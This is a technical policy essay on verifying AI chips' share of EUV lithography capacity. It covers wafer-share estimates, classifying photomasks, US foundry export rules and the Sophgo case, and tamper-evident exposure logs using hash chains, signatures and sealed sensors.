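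Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process generation by an estimated price per wafer. TSMC took in $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, which at $20,000 each is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, so it estimates the global total at 445,000.

For demand, Epoch starts with the number of accelerators each company sold, which it infers largely from revenue, and converts this into wafers:

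wafers = chips / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yield is the fraction of dies that pass their tests, and packaging yield is the fraction that survive packaging. With 60 dies per wafer, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, making a million accelerators with one die each would take about 25,000 wafers. Epoch puts typical die yields on advanced processes between 50% and 85%. The same accelerators would take about 35,000 wafers at 50% and about 21,000 at 85%. An exposure log would remove this uncertainty because it counts the wafers directly.

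Wafers leave the factory weeks before their chips are sold, so Epoch also shifts demand about 10 weeks earlier. It then adds chips that companies made but hadn't sold, including about 700,000 Nvidia H200s that Reuters reported were in stock at the end of 2025. A log would need neither correction, because it records when each wafer was exposed, whether or not the chips are sold.

Epoch has published slightly different results using this approach. The *Methodology* puts the share at about 10% for 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for 2024 and 2025. The four companies used roughly 400,000 wafers in both the 10% and 12% estimates, so much of the difference seems to come from the total wafer supply. The 12% estimate uses a 16-week lag and a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, whereas the quarterly figures in the *Methodology* add up to about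 3.8 million for 2025.

Wafer prices are another source of error. Epoch AI's count of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers for 2025 is 1.278 million, about 8% more than SemiAnalysis's 1.185 million. Epoch suggests that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer may be too low in some quarters. The two counts are close for estimates from public data, but an 8% difference would be far too large for a verifier looking for undeclared production.

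The other 88% includes some AI production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists several AI chip designers that it doesn't track, including Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Huawei, and it leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips in AI data centres. Whatever it cannot assign goes into a remainder that also contains Apple's and Qualcomm's chips, unused capacity and errors in the model. The data are also slow to arrive; in late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still described coverage that ended with 2025.

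SemiAnalysis's figure is much higher. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output that year and 86% in 2027. Their estimate comes from the firm's own models of foundry output and accelerator production, which track the processes each chip family uses and how quickly its production grows.

The two estimates differ in what they count as AI. Epoch's covers accelerators from four designers, while SemiAnalysis's includes the processors that run alongside accelerators and the chips that connect them. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* is inconsistent about this distinction. It says at the top that 86% of N3 capacity could go to "AI accelerators", but later describes that share as AI-related wafers.

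The Epoch and SemiAnalysis estimates also divide by different totals. Epoch's total includes 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre wafers, and most accelerators in 2025 came from the 4- and 5-nanometre processes. SemiAnalysis counts only wafers from the 3-nanometre process, N3, at a time when Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are moving to it. N3 wafers make up about 37% of Epoch's 2025 total, so with that mix, an AI share of 60% at N3 would be about 22% of all the wafers, before counting AI chips made on the older processes. AI's share of N3 is forecast to reach 86% in 2027, partly because phone processors are moving to the 2-nanometre process, which would raise that share even if the number of AI wafers stayed the same.

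Both figures give every wafer the same weight, so neither measures EUV use. Published layer counts allow a rough conversion. If a 3-nanometre wafer needs 20 passes, a 4- or 5-nanometre wafer needs 14, and all of the four companies' wafers in 2025 were 4- or 5-nanometre, then Epoch's 10% of wafers becomes about 9% of passes. The real figure was probably a little higher, since some accelerators were already on 3-nanometre processes and N3E needs fewer passes than the original N3.

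That conversion covers only logic. A figure for all EUV use would also need the number of passes used for DRAM and the share of those passes that went to HBM, but Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars. Converting dollars to passes would require estimates of the price per bit, the bits per wafer and the number of EUV layers in each generation of memory, and an error in any of them would carry through to the result.

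## Deciding what type of product a photomask makes

An exposure log can record 5,000 EUV passes for design D-4471, but it doesn't show whether D-4471 is a phone processor. The product type comes from the product declaration, which a verifier could partly check using the masks. Nobody appears to have published a trial of classifying chips this way, so the account of masks below is inferred from how engineers lay out chips.

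### What the pattern shows

Die size is the easiest clue to read from a mask. Narrow lanes separate the dies to leave room for sawing them apart later, so any one mask shows how many dies fill the field and how large each one is. Eight dies would suit a phone processor, while a single die of 800 square millimetres could be an AI accelerator, a gaming graphics chip or a data-centre network switch.

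The arithmetic circuits narrow down the product type a little. An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so designers copy one block of arithmetic circuits dozens or hundreds of times. In the chip's lowest layers, the copies look like rows of identical tiles. A phone processor looks less regular because its cores, graphics unit, camera circuits and modem all differ. But gaming graphics chips also consist mostly of repeated tiles, so the pattern doesn't single out accelerators.

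An inspector could probably tell a DRAM mask from a logic mask at a glance. The DRAM array, which stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor, covers most of the die. Most processors contain blocks of SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors per bit, and these blocks stand out because they are dense and regular.

A chip's connections to its neighbours are more revealing. An HBM stack has 1,024 data connections in the generations up to HBM3E and 2,048 in HBM4, whereas a typical graphics memory chip has 32. A processor that uses HBM needs a matching bank of circuits along the edge where the stack will sit. In a single layer, however, those circuits could look much like the ones that join two logic dies in one package.

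| Feature | One EUV layer | Full design | Finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die size | Visible | Visible | Measurable once someone opens the package |
| Arithmetic blocks | Repeated tiles of uncertain purpose | Number and type of units | Number still switched on |
| Memory | SRAM or DRAM, rough amount | Exact capacity | Capacity still switched on |
| Interfaces | Dense banks of uncertain type | Type and width | What they connect to |
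| Processing speed | No evidence | Intended speed | Measurable |
| End user | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence without sales records |

An inspector needs most of the mask set, including the DUV masks, to work out what a block computes, because the shapes on one layer don't show a whole circuit. A transistor's gate may be on one mask, its contacts on the next and its wiring on several more.

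Even the full design doesn't specify how fast the chip will run. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A hypothetical accelerator might have 250,000 units that each do one multiplication and one addition on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.2 gigahertz, it would perform 600 trillion operations a second and score 4,800. At 0.9 gigahertz, it would score 3,600. The same masks could therefore be used to make chips on both sides of a legal limit.

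### The US foundry rule

The closest working precedent for a product declaration at a chip factory is a US export rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the rule to stop foundries from unknowingly making restricted AI chips for Chinese companies.

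Earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still reach the restricted performance level, and that customers might lie about performance. It also doubted that foundries could rely on design files, because a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's file, and performance can be hard to assess even with the file. BIS therefore based the rule on the process generation, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

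The rule starts from a presumption. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. This covers all logic made with EUV. The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The chip's designer is on a list of approved designers or qualifies as an authorised one. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and agree to give the foundry information for BIS.
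2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside those embargoed places, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

Nobody has to count individual transistors. BIS multiplies the area of a die by the transistor density that its process allows. For a package with several dies, the total is

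N = ρ₁A₁ + ρ₂A₂ + … + ρₙAₙ

where ρ is the density and A the area of each die. With an illustrative density of 150 million transistors per square millimetre, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres counts as 15 billion transistors and an 800-square-millimetre accelerator as 120 billion. Any single die of 200 square millimetres or more fails the 30-billion test.

A mask register would already list each design's die size and could also list its process, so a verifier could do this calculation for every design before production. It would work well as a first filter because few phone processors are big enough to exceed the threshold, and it is hard to make a modern single-die accelerator that stays below it. But many gaming and PC chips would also exceed it.

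The reporting duties cover less than a verifier would need. Every quarter, a foundry that makes presumed or confirmed AI chips for an authorised designer must give BIS the designer's details, product names, model numbers if known, and quantities sold. It also files a vetting form that covers warning signs such as a freight company as the final destination or a customer who seems to be overpaying. The foundry does not have to report on approved designers, which include Nvidia and Apple, so these reports would not help anyone work out how TSMC divides its EUV capacity between the two.

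The foundry rule's legal position became uncertain in May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced the worldwide licence requirement that the foundry rule relied on. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow it (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

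BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November and kept an amended version of the foundry presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the changes took effect on 19 November and public comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The main change for foundries is that some designers can no longer use the transistor tests and now need approved or authorised status. These designers have a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The change aims to stop Chinese-backed shell companies from splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall below the limit.

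Authorised status is also becoming harder to keep. The original rules let a designer qualify without applying for approval until April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer must have applied, and its authorised status lasts only 180 days from the application.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says the original rule was meant to classify chips correctly and to give the government direct oversight of designers and packaging companies. The 2026 changes mostly strengthen the oversight. That may be sensible for export control, where the main worry is who gets the chips, but a verifier cannot learn how many of Nvidia's wafers are for gaming cards by vetting the company.

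The presumption itself would be worth copying in a mask register, which could count every EUV logic design as an accelerator until its owner provided evidence of another use. Designs with late or missing declarations would then count toward the chipmaker's cap.

A US licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) also requires applicants to certify that a chip export would not delay orders from American customers, and to make a certification about foundry capacity that could otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips. An exposure log would be much better evidence for the capacity claim than a company's own estimate.

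### The Sophgo dies in Huawei's accelerators

The foundry rule was a response to a case in which dies that TSMC made for another company ended up in Huawei's accelerators. Huawei had been under strict US export restrictions since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a main computing die in Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

The House Select Committee on China says the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm that it calls a front company. According to the committee, Sophgo ordered the wafers as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

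TSMC had the design's pattern files and knew the die size, the process, the number of wafers and where it was sending them. Public accounts don't establish whether anyone at TSMC knew or suspected that the dies were for Huawei. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, criticize TSMC for weak checks on its end customers, but this isn't evidence that it knew. TSMC had made earlier Ascend processors for Huawei before the restrictions. If the new layout resembled the old one, comparing them might have raised suspicion, provided that TSMC's contracts allowed the comparison.

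Outsiders also struggled to estimate the scale. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported thousands of wafers. The committee later said there were millions of dies and cited another SemiAnalysis report for a value of roughly $500 million. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or about 3 million dies at 60 per wafer before allowing for defects. TSMC's lot records would have shown the exact number of wafers.

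By August 2026 TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion and had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the House Select Committee on China. In January 2025 the US government had put Sophgo on its Entity List, a register of companies subject to special export restrictions, and issued the foundry rule. Worries about hidden customers continued after the rule. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that in June two senators asked for tighter rules to keep foundries from making AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

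If the mask register and exposure log had existed in 2023, they would have linked every wafer to a design code and to Sophgo, but not to Huawei, because Huawei's name had no reason to appear on a mask, in a recipe or in a lot history. Masks and lot records identify a design and the customer who ordered it, but not necessarily the company that will use the chips.

How much this matters depends on what the accounting is for. If Sophgo had truthfully declared the design as an AI accelerator, the verifier would have assigned its wafers to the right product type but the wrong user. The wafers would still have counted toward a cap on total accelerator production, but a ban on supplying Huawei would have failed. If Sophgo had declared the design as something else, the large die and its arithmetic blocks would have given the verifier a reason to question the declaration.

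The register would also have made the discovery more useful. Once TechInsights had photographed the die, the verifier could have asked TSMC to compare the images with its registered designs, found the matching code, and looked up every wafer exposed with those masks. The verifier could then have watched for similar layouts from other customers.

The Ascend dies, however, belonged to the 7-nanometre generation, and TSMC has made such chips both with a few EUV layers and with none. If the Sophgo wafers used the version without EUV, they would not have appeared in an EUV log.

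### Designs that fit more than one product

Sophgo's dies had one main purpose, although their user was hidden. Other dies are harder to label because the designer doesn't know, or hasn't yet decided, which product they will go into.

Graphics chips are the clearest example of the same masks making more than one type of product. Nvidia has used the same die, called AD102, in the GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40S data-centre board, so the masks and wafers are identical. The product type can be known only when the company assembles and sells the board, and even then a buyer can use gaming cards for AI. The US presumption refers to chips "designed or marketed" for data centres, and inspecting the silicon can't show how a company markets it.

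Because of dies like this, the product declaration includes an estimated split that is corrected later. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 graphics wafers with 20 EUV passes each, and the designer expects to sell 80% of the working dies for gaming. The verifier would initially assign 160,000 passes to gaming and 40,000 to AI. If only 60% go to gaming, the correction moves another 40,000 passes to AI, doubling the AI total for this design. A verifier enforcing a strict cap might prefer to count every pass as AI until the sales figures arrive.

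Classifying server processors with AI units depends more on the definition of an AI chip than on evidence. Intel, for instance, has included matrix-multiplication units in the cores of its Xeon server processors since 2023. A review of the full design can show how many of these units a processor has, so it can establish the product type before production if the parties have agreed on a definition. The mere presence of AI circuits would be a poor test, since phone processors have them too. HBM is also an imperfect test, because Intel's Xeon Max was a server processor with HBM. A threshold based on total processing performance would probably work better, though it would need revising as ordinary processors improve. The choice of definition can also change AI's measured share of EUV use, much as including or excluding HBM does.

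Small dies that share a package, or chiplets, are harder to judge from the masks. BIS warned that a customer could order a die just below the transistor threshold and have another company package it into a product above the threshold. At the illustrative density used earlier, a die of 100 square millimetres counts as 15 billion transistors, which is below the threshold, but a package with four of them has 60 billion, which is above it. The full design should show that the die has circuits for connecting to others, but not how many others it will join. AMD has used the same processor chiplets in desktop and server chips. For most chiplets, the final product isn't certain until they reach the packaging plant.

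HBM dies are much easier to distinguish from ordinary DRAM because of their vertical connections, called through-silicon vias. In the January 2025 rule, BIS added a threshold of more than 3,000 vias per die to its definition of advanced DRAM, partly so that its controls would cover HBM. The vias are too coarse to need EUV, but the EUV patterns have to leave gaps for them, so even one EUV mask may reveal that a die is HBM. The full mask set should be enough to tell before the first wafer is exposed. The number of vias matters because some ordinary server memory also uses stacked dies, but with fewer vias.

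Companies sometimes switch off faulty or unwanted parts of a finished die, which can complicate its classification. Nvidia's A800, made for China in 2022, was a version of its A100 accelerator with slower connections to other chips. A verifier would count both as accelerators, so the slower connections would not affect the accounting. Disabled features would matter if a company switched off most of a chip's arithmetic units and asked the verifier to reclassify it.

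The verifier can know a chip's final features only after the company has tested and configured it, and must also check whether that configuration is permanent. Blowing fuses on the die is hard to reverse, but the next update could remove a software limit. In 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060 graphics card with a limit on its cryptocurrency-mining speed, then accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. A cautious rule would classify a die by what it could do with all its parts enabled, unless the company could show that nobody could practically restore the disabled ones.

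### Checking a declaration

A verifier can check a declaration in four main ways, which become available at different times. Only design review can happen before the factory prints any wafers. The reviewer would read the full design on the chipmaker's premises, confirm that the file matches the registered hash, count the arithmetic units and identify the interfaces. This should expose an accelerator that its owner has declared as a phone processor. It would be much less reliable for graphics chips and chiplets, and BIS's doubts about judging performance from design files apply too. The reviewer might need the customer's consent as well as the foundry's. Reviewing the file also doesn't prove that the photomask carries the same design.

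Die inspection closes that last gap. A laboratory takes a die from a finished wafer, removes its layers one at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope. One good die may be enough for a design, because every wafer printed with the same masks has the same pattern. A major revision would need another inspection. The verifier should choose the wafer from the exposure log, because a chipmaker could otherwise supply a die from another product. The method destroys the die, happens months after the first exposures and does not reveal the customer's plans.

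Packaging records show which dies went into each package and how many HBM stacks the plant placed beside them. A package with two 800-square-millimetre logic dies and eight HBM stacks is almost certainly an accelerator, even if it was declared as something else. For chiplets, these records are the best evidence of product type. Their reliability depends on the packaging company, which is presumably why BIS accepts attestations from a vetted list. A customer could also store bare dies, or send some of them to a plant that doesn't report to the verifier. The product type of those dies should stay provisional until they appear in packaging records.

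For graphics chips, the verifier has to rely on sales records. It would compare the declared split with the number of gaming cards and data-centre boards the company sold, and could ask large buyers to confirm their purchases. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends comparing a customer's declared use with corporate records that show its actual line of business. With a customer like Sophgo, the verifier would have asked which of its own products needed millions of large AI dies.

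Avellar also recommends searching company filings for concealed owners, but notes that this can screen buyers before a sale, not monitor them continuously. A buyer that looks legitimate at the time of sale can resell its chips later. Sales records also come from companies with an interest in the result, and a small shell company may have few records.

Running all four checks on every design would be slow, and most designs wouldn't need it. A foundry may print hundreds of designs a year, many in tiny quantities. The verifier could rank designs by EUV passes and start with those that have the most, along with any design that fails the transistor test or has an HBM or die-to-die interface. It should also review a few small designs at random, since a company could otherwise avoid review by splitting one large accelerator order among several design codes, each with too few passes to be checked.

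## Making exposure records hard to alter

A verifier would use the exposure log to decide which designs to review and which wafers to take apart. A chipmaker that could rewrite the log could therefore steer the verifier away from its accelerators.

### Who can change the records today

Factory engineers write recipes and correct mistakes in a lot's history. The manufacturing execution system (MES) normally records who made a correction, but an administrator with direct access to the database may be able to change both the entry and the record of who corrected it.

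Changing the scanner's own records requires different access from changing those in the MES. *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, puts the MES and the factory's equipment in separate security domains. According to the guide, suppliers have varying degrees of access to a factory, sometimes through a room with its own network. ASML supplies the scanner's software, so it could change what the machine logs. A government that controls the site could order the engineers, the administrators and ASML's local staff to cooperate, and prosecute anyone who told the verifier.

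Factories catch careless errors in mask identifiers and pulse counts because people use those records for quality control and billing. But a chipmaker hiding accelerators could keep accurate records for its engineers and send the verifier a copy of the database with some mask identifiers swapped. The factory wouldn't use that copy to make chips, so the swaps wouldn't cause bad yields that could reveal them.

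### Falsified records in other factories

There appears to be no public case of forged exposure records from an EUV scanner, but manufacturers have falsified other records when much less was at stake. Mitsubishi Electric's *Update on investigation into improper quality control practices* (2021) describes programs that automatically generated inspection records for railway air conditioners. The factory had tested the units' cooling at its ordinary temperature instead of the temperature in the Japanese standard, and it shipped up to 73,986 units to 93 customers. At another plant, staff showed false diagrams to inspectors from UL, an American safety certification body.

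The Panasonic Industry External Investigation Committee's *Investigation Report* (2024) covers materials closer to chipmaking, including the resins that protect finished chips. Staff changed some resin recipes after certification without telling UL. From the 1980s, when UL's inspectors asked for samples of certain products, staff gave them different products instead. Making the visits unannounced didn't help much, because company staff still fetched the samples. An inspector who wants a wafer from a particular lot should go with the person who collects it.

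In a similar case, a Hitachi Chemical official said the company had fabricated inspection figures for chip sealing materials to meet customers' specifications (The Japan Times, 2018). The case closest to EUV is only an allegation, reported by TechPowerUp (2022), that current and former Samsung employees falsified the yields of the company's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre processes. Samsung played down the matter but opened an investigation. If the allegation is true, the employees deceived Samsung's own management, among others.

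These cases show that ordinary employees can keep up a deception for decades without government help and that software can produce the paperwork, though they aren't evidence of how often chipmakers falsify records.

### What factory security standards cover

The chip industry has written its own cybersecurity standards, mostly to keep attackers out of factories. Amano writes in *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards* that a major foundry had to pause production in 2018 to investigate machines infected with ransomware. In early 2022, SEMI published E187, which sets minimum security requirements for factory equipment, and E188, which is meant to stop suppliers from bringing in malware.

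Padmanabhan's *New SEMI White Paper Offers Guidance on SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Standard Compliance* lists 12 core requirements in the SEMI E187 cybersecurity standard, including access control and log management. Digitimes' *SEMI releases cybersecurity reference architecture for semiconductor manufacturing environment* gives a minimum retention period of one month for event logs. That is too short for a verifier who reconciles records every quarter and may want to trace a wafer that spent six months in production. According to SEMI, E187 applies to computers that run Windows or Linux, so it may not cover specialised controllers inside a scanner.

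A newer standard, E191, could be more useful. SEMI published it in October 2024 to define how suppliers' computers report their operating system, version and build number to the factory. A verifier could compare these reports over time and ask about any unexplained change, although the reports would not cover every program on the machine.

None of this protects an outsider against a factory that falsifies its own records. Lynn and colleagues' draft leaves "immutable records" (records that nobody can alter) to later versions.

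### Chaining the entries

Tamper-evident logging assumes that someone may take full control of the computer that keeps the log. The method below largely follows Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), which has a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

The first step is a hash chain. The machine hashes each new entry together with the code from the entry before it:

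Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is entry number j, Yⱼ is its code and H is the hash function. Each code therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A simplified hash lets readers check the effect by hand. In this example, a scanner exposes three single-wafer lots, the first and third with the phone processor mask, plate 31842, and the second with an accelerator mask, plate 40517. Each code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the plate number, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from zero. Later, the chipmaker changes the second entry to plate 31842 to hide the accelerator.

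| Entry | Original plate | Original code | Altered plate | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31842 | 935 | 31842 | 935 |
| 2 | 40517 | 709 | 31842 | 10 |
| 3 | 31842 | 980 | 31842 | 248 |

The third entry is the same in both versions, but its code has changed from 980 to 248. Anyone who wrote down 980 at the time can tell that someone has altered the log. With this toy hash, a forger could easily find different entries that also give 980, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

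If nobody outside the factory has the number 980, the chain gives almost no protection against the chipmaker, who can change an entry and then replace all the later codes. The log in *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs made with AI, has this weakness because one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The chipmaker could also delete the third entry and present a valid two-entry chain that ends in 709, so the outsider needs to keep the number of entries along with the latest code.

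### Signing them at the machine

The second step is a digital signature. The scanner, or a device attached to it, holds a private key and signs each code as it writes the entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an MES administrator without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered entry.

The device should sign each exposure record immediately. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) describes attacks on computers that exploit the short delay between an event and its log entry. If exposure records stayed unsigned in the MES overnight, a dishonest employee would have hours to edit them.

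Someone who stole the private key could sign an entirely new history, so the third step is to keep changing the key. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the machine authenticates entry j with a secret key Aⱼ, hashes the key to produce the next one, and destroys the old one:

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

A thief who breaks in after the third entry finds only A₄. To replace the accelerator entry, the thief would need A₂, which cannot be calculated from A₄ because a hash cannot be run backwards. The verifier, who has kept A₁ in a safe place, can calculate all the later keys and check the whole log.

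But a verifier with A₁ could also forge entries. In a dispute, the chipmaker could not prove that the verifier had not changed the log. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object to shared-key schemes partly because the public cannot verify them. A device could instead create a new pair of signing keys each day, use the old private key to sign the new public key, and then delete the old private key. Anyone could check the signatures, but only the device could make them. Yavuz and colleagues warn that public-key methods require a lot of computation, but this would hardly matter in the invented factory, which makes only one pass every 26 seconds on average.

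### Depositing the latest code

In the fourth step, the device regularly sends its latest code and entry count to someone outside the factory. The code reveals almost nothing about production, and the outsider doesn't need access to the log.

Shorter intervals between deposits limit the damage if a chipmaker does obtain the current key. The invented factory makes about 3,300 passes a day, so with hourly deposits the chipmaker could rewrite at most about 137 passes before the next deposit with the outsider. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as adjustable, with more frequent contact for machines more likely to be compromised.

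Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine is honest until an attacker captures it, which doesn't fit a chipmaker that has owned the factory from the first day. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach distrust the log's keeper from the start, which fits better. They rely on auditors to compare the codes the keeper issues and demand proof that the entries behind them have not changed. The log is tamper-evident only if the auditors do these checks. They must also all see the same codes, or a chipmaker could show one history to the Dutch government and another to the US government. Making the codes public would prevent this.

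To keep these proofs short, Crosby and Wallach arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, like the one proposed earlier for mask patterns. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million took 3 kilobytes of data in their prototype, whereas an ordinary chain might require 800 megabytes. A log that size would hold 67 years of the invented factory's passes. A chipmaker could therefore keep the full log on site and still prove to a distant verifier that a particular pass was in it. The tree also lets the chipmaker delete old data under agreed rules and prove that nothing else is missing, which would help with bulky field-by-field records.

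Similar systems already run on a large scale. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several, including Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It contrasts them with Amazon's CloudTrail, whose integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon and so fail if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An exposure log that only the chipmaker could vouch for would likewise fail in a dispute with the chipmaker.

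Each machine can also periodically write another machine's latest code into its own log, as Schneier and Kelsey suggest, so that a forger has to alter both logs. Exchanging codes within one factory would add little protection, because one company controls all the scanners. Forging records would be much harder if a TSMC scanner in Taiwan exchanged codes with an SK hynix scanner in South Korea.

None of these steps can stop a chipmaker from destroying the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion takes a physical medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can only reveal the loss, and the chipmaker may then blame a broken disk. Busy computers can also lose entries by accident. Zhao and colleagues found that existing tamper-evident systems lost up to 98% of their data under heavy load, although their own system, Nitro, lost almost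 none. But a scanner produces so few entries that overload would be a weak excuse. The verifier could remove most of the incentive to delete entries by counting every missing pass as an accelerator pass until the chipmaker shows otherwise.

### False entries with valid signatures

A signature proves that a device wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. If the chipmaker tells the device that plate 40517 is plate 31842, the device will sign the false number and the chain will preserve it. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control of the machine. Kelsey wrote years later, in an email reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. Crosby and Wallach also accept that a malicious source could put garbage into their log.

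Exposures can also be left out of the record. If the device numbers each pass, a missing number shows that someone removed an entry, but a pass the device never learns of leaves no gap in the sequence. Physical evidence, such as the number of wafers the factory bought, could expose the omission. The device's position in the factory determines how many people could feed it false information or keep it from learning of a pass.

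### Three places to record an exposure

The exposure record could come from the MES, the scanner's controller (the computer that runs the machine), or a sealed sensor that belongs to the verifier. Monitoring AI chips involves a similar choice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares security features built into the chips with separate devices that tap their network connections or measure their power use. The built-in features could give the fullest account of a chip's activity, but a state would have to trust the chip's supplier. Separate devices could be added to existing hardware, but they need tamper-proof enclosures that engineers have not yet developed.

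| Place | What it could record | Who must be honest |
|---|---|---|
| MES | Lot, product code, rework, mask and scanner | Chipmaker's staff and software supplier |
| Scanner controller | Mask, wafer, time, fields and possibly dose | ASML, and anyone able to alter the controller or its key |
| Sealed sensor | Wafer count and time, and the mask code if it has a clear view | The sensor's makers and whoever guards its seals |

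The MES is the easiest place to start, and it is the only system that records the product code and the reason for rework. Adding a signing program there would not contaminate anything or affect the scanner's warranty. However, a fault in the MES could stop the whole factory, so the program should read from a copy of the database instead of the live system. The weakness is that the chipmaker's administrators would control everything the program reads.

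The scanner's controller is closer to the exposure. It must move the wafer and mask to print anything, so hiding a pass from it is difficult without changing its software. If ASML wrote the signing program and installed it during scheduled maintenance, most of the warranty objection would disappear, and the clean room would need no new hardware. Installation and testing would probably still require some downtime. Lynn and colleagues note that factories have very few opportunities for outages and that engineers often cannot patch older systems. Early EUV scanners might therefore need a separate signing device on their data connection.

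The signing key also needs physical protection. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the private key of a location-reporting AI chip can fake its location, and anyone who stole a scanner's key could likewise fake its exposure records. They describe secure enclosures that destroy an AI chip if they detect tampering. A scanner costs well over €100 million, so its enclosure should erase only the key. The scanner could keep printing, but the verifier would know that its signed log had ended.

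A sealed sensor would depend least on the chipmaker's and ASML's software. One version would count wafers as they pass from the track to the scanner while a camera reads the code on the mask rather than the one on its pod. The sensor couldn't distinguish rework from a first exposure, and it would misidentify a mask with a false code, so the verifier would still have to inspect masks and check the count against the MES. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a sensor on an EUV scanner.

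Chipmakers would object most strongly to this option, and their first concern would be downtime. Stopping ASML's fastest current scanner for an hour could prevent 230 passes. At 20 passes per wafer, that is enough for 11.5 wafers, or about 690 large accelerator dies before subtracting defective ones. A sensor outside the scanner could fail without stopping production if it had its own power supply and could not send commands. The factory could install it during planned maintenance and, if it failed, replace it at the next opportunity.

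The second concern is the warranty. ASML's terms for EUV scanners don't appear to be public, but a supplier could reasonably refuse to pay for damage from a device it had not approved. ASML would need to approve the mounting and agree in advance how to investigate a fault. That agreement would be much easier to reach if the sensor weren't bolted to the scanner or wired into it. If the sensor connects to the factory's network, E188 provides rules for checking new devices for malware.

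Contamination is the most serious technical objection. Lynn and colleagues note that even a minute amount of dust can disrupt chipmaking. A device inside the scanner's vacuum could also release gases that damage the mirrors, so the verifier's devices should stay outside it. Wafer counters and cameras could use sealed, fanless housings that the factory has tested for particles, and a power meter could sit outside the clean room. A power meter could not identify the mask, but it could show that a scanner was busy when its log listed it as idle.

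The controller is probably the best place for the main record, with the MES supplying lot and product information. Verifiers could use sealed sensors on some scanners to check the controllers' counts. If the chipmaker didn't know which sensors were switched on, it would have to behave as though they all were.

### ASML as a signer

ASML could create a signing key for each scanner and vouch for the matching public key. It is well placed to do this because its embedded software controls all its lithography systems, according to the company's website (cited in TNW, 2024). ASML also has no obvious reason to help one chipmaker disguise accelerators as phone processors. But it has few EUV customers and depends on them for its income, so it might hesitate to report that one of the largest had tampered with a machine.

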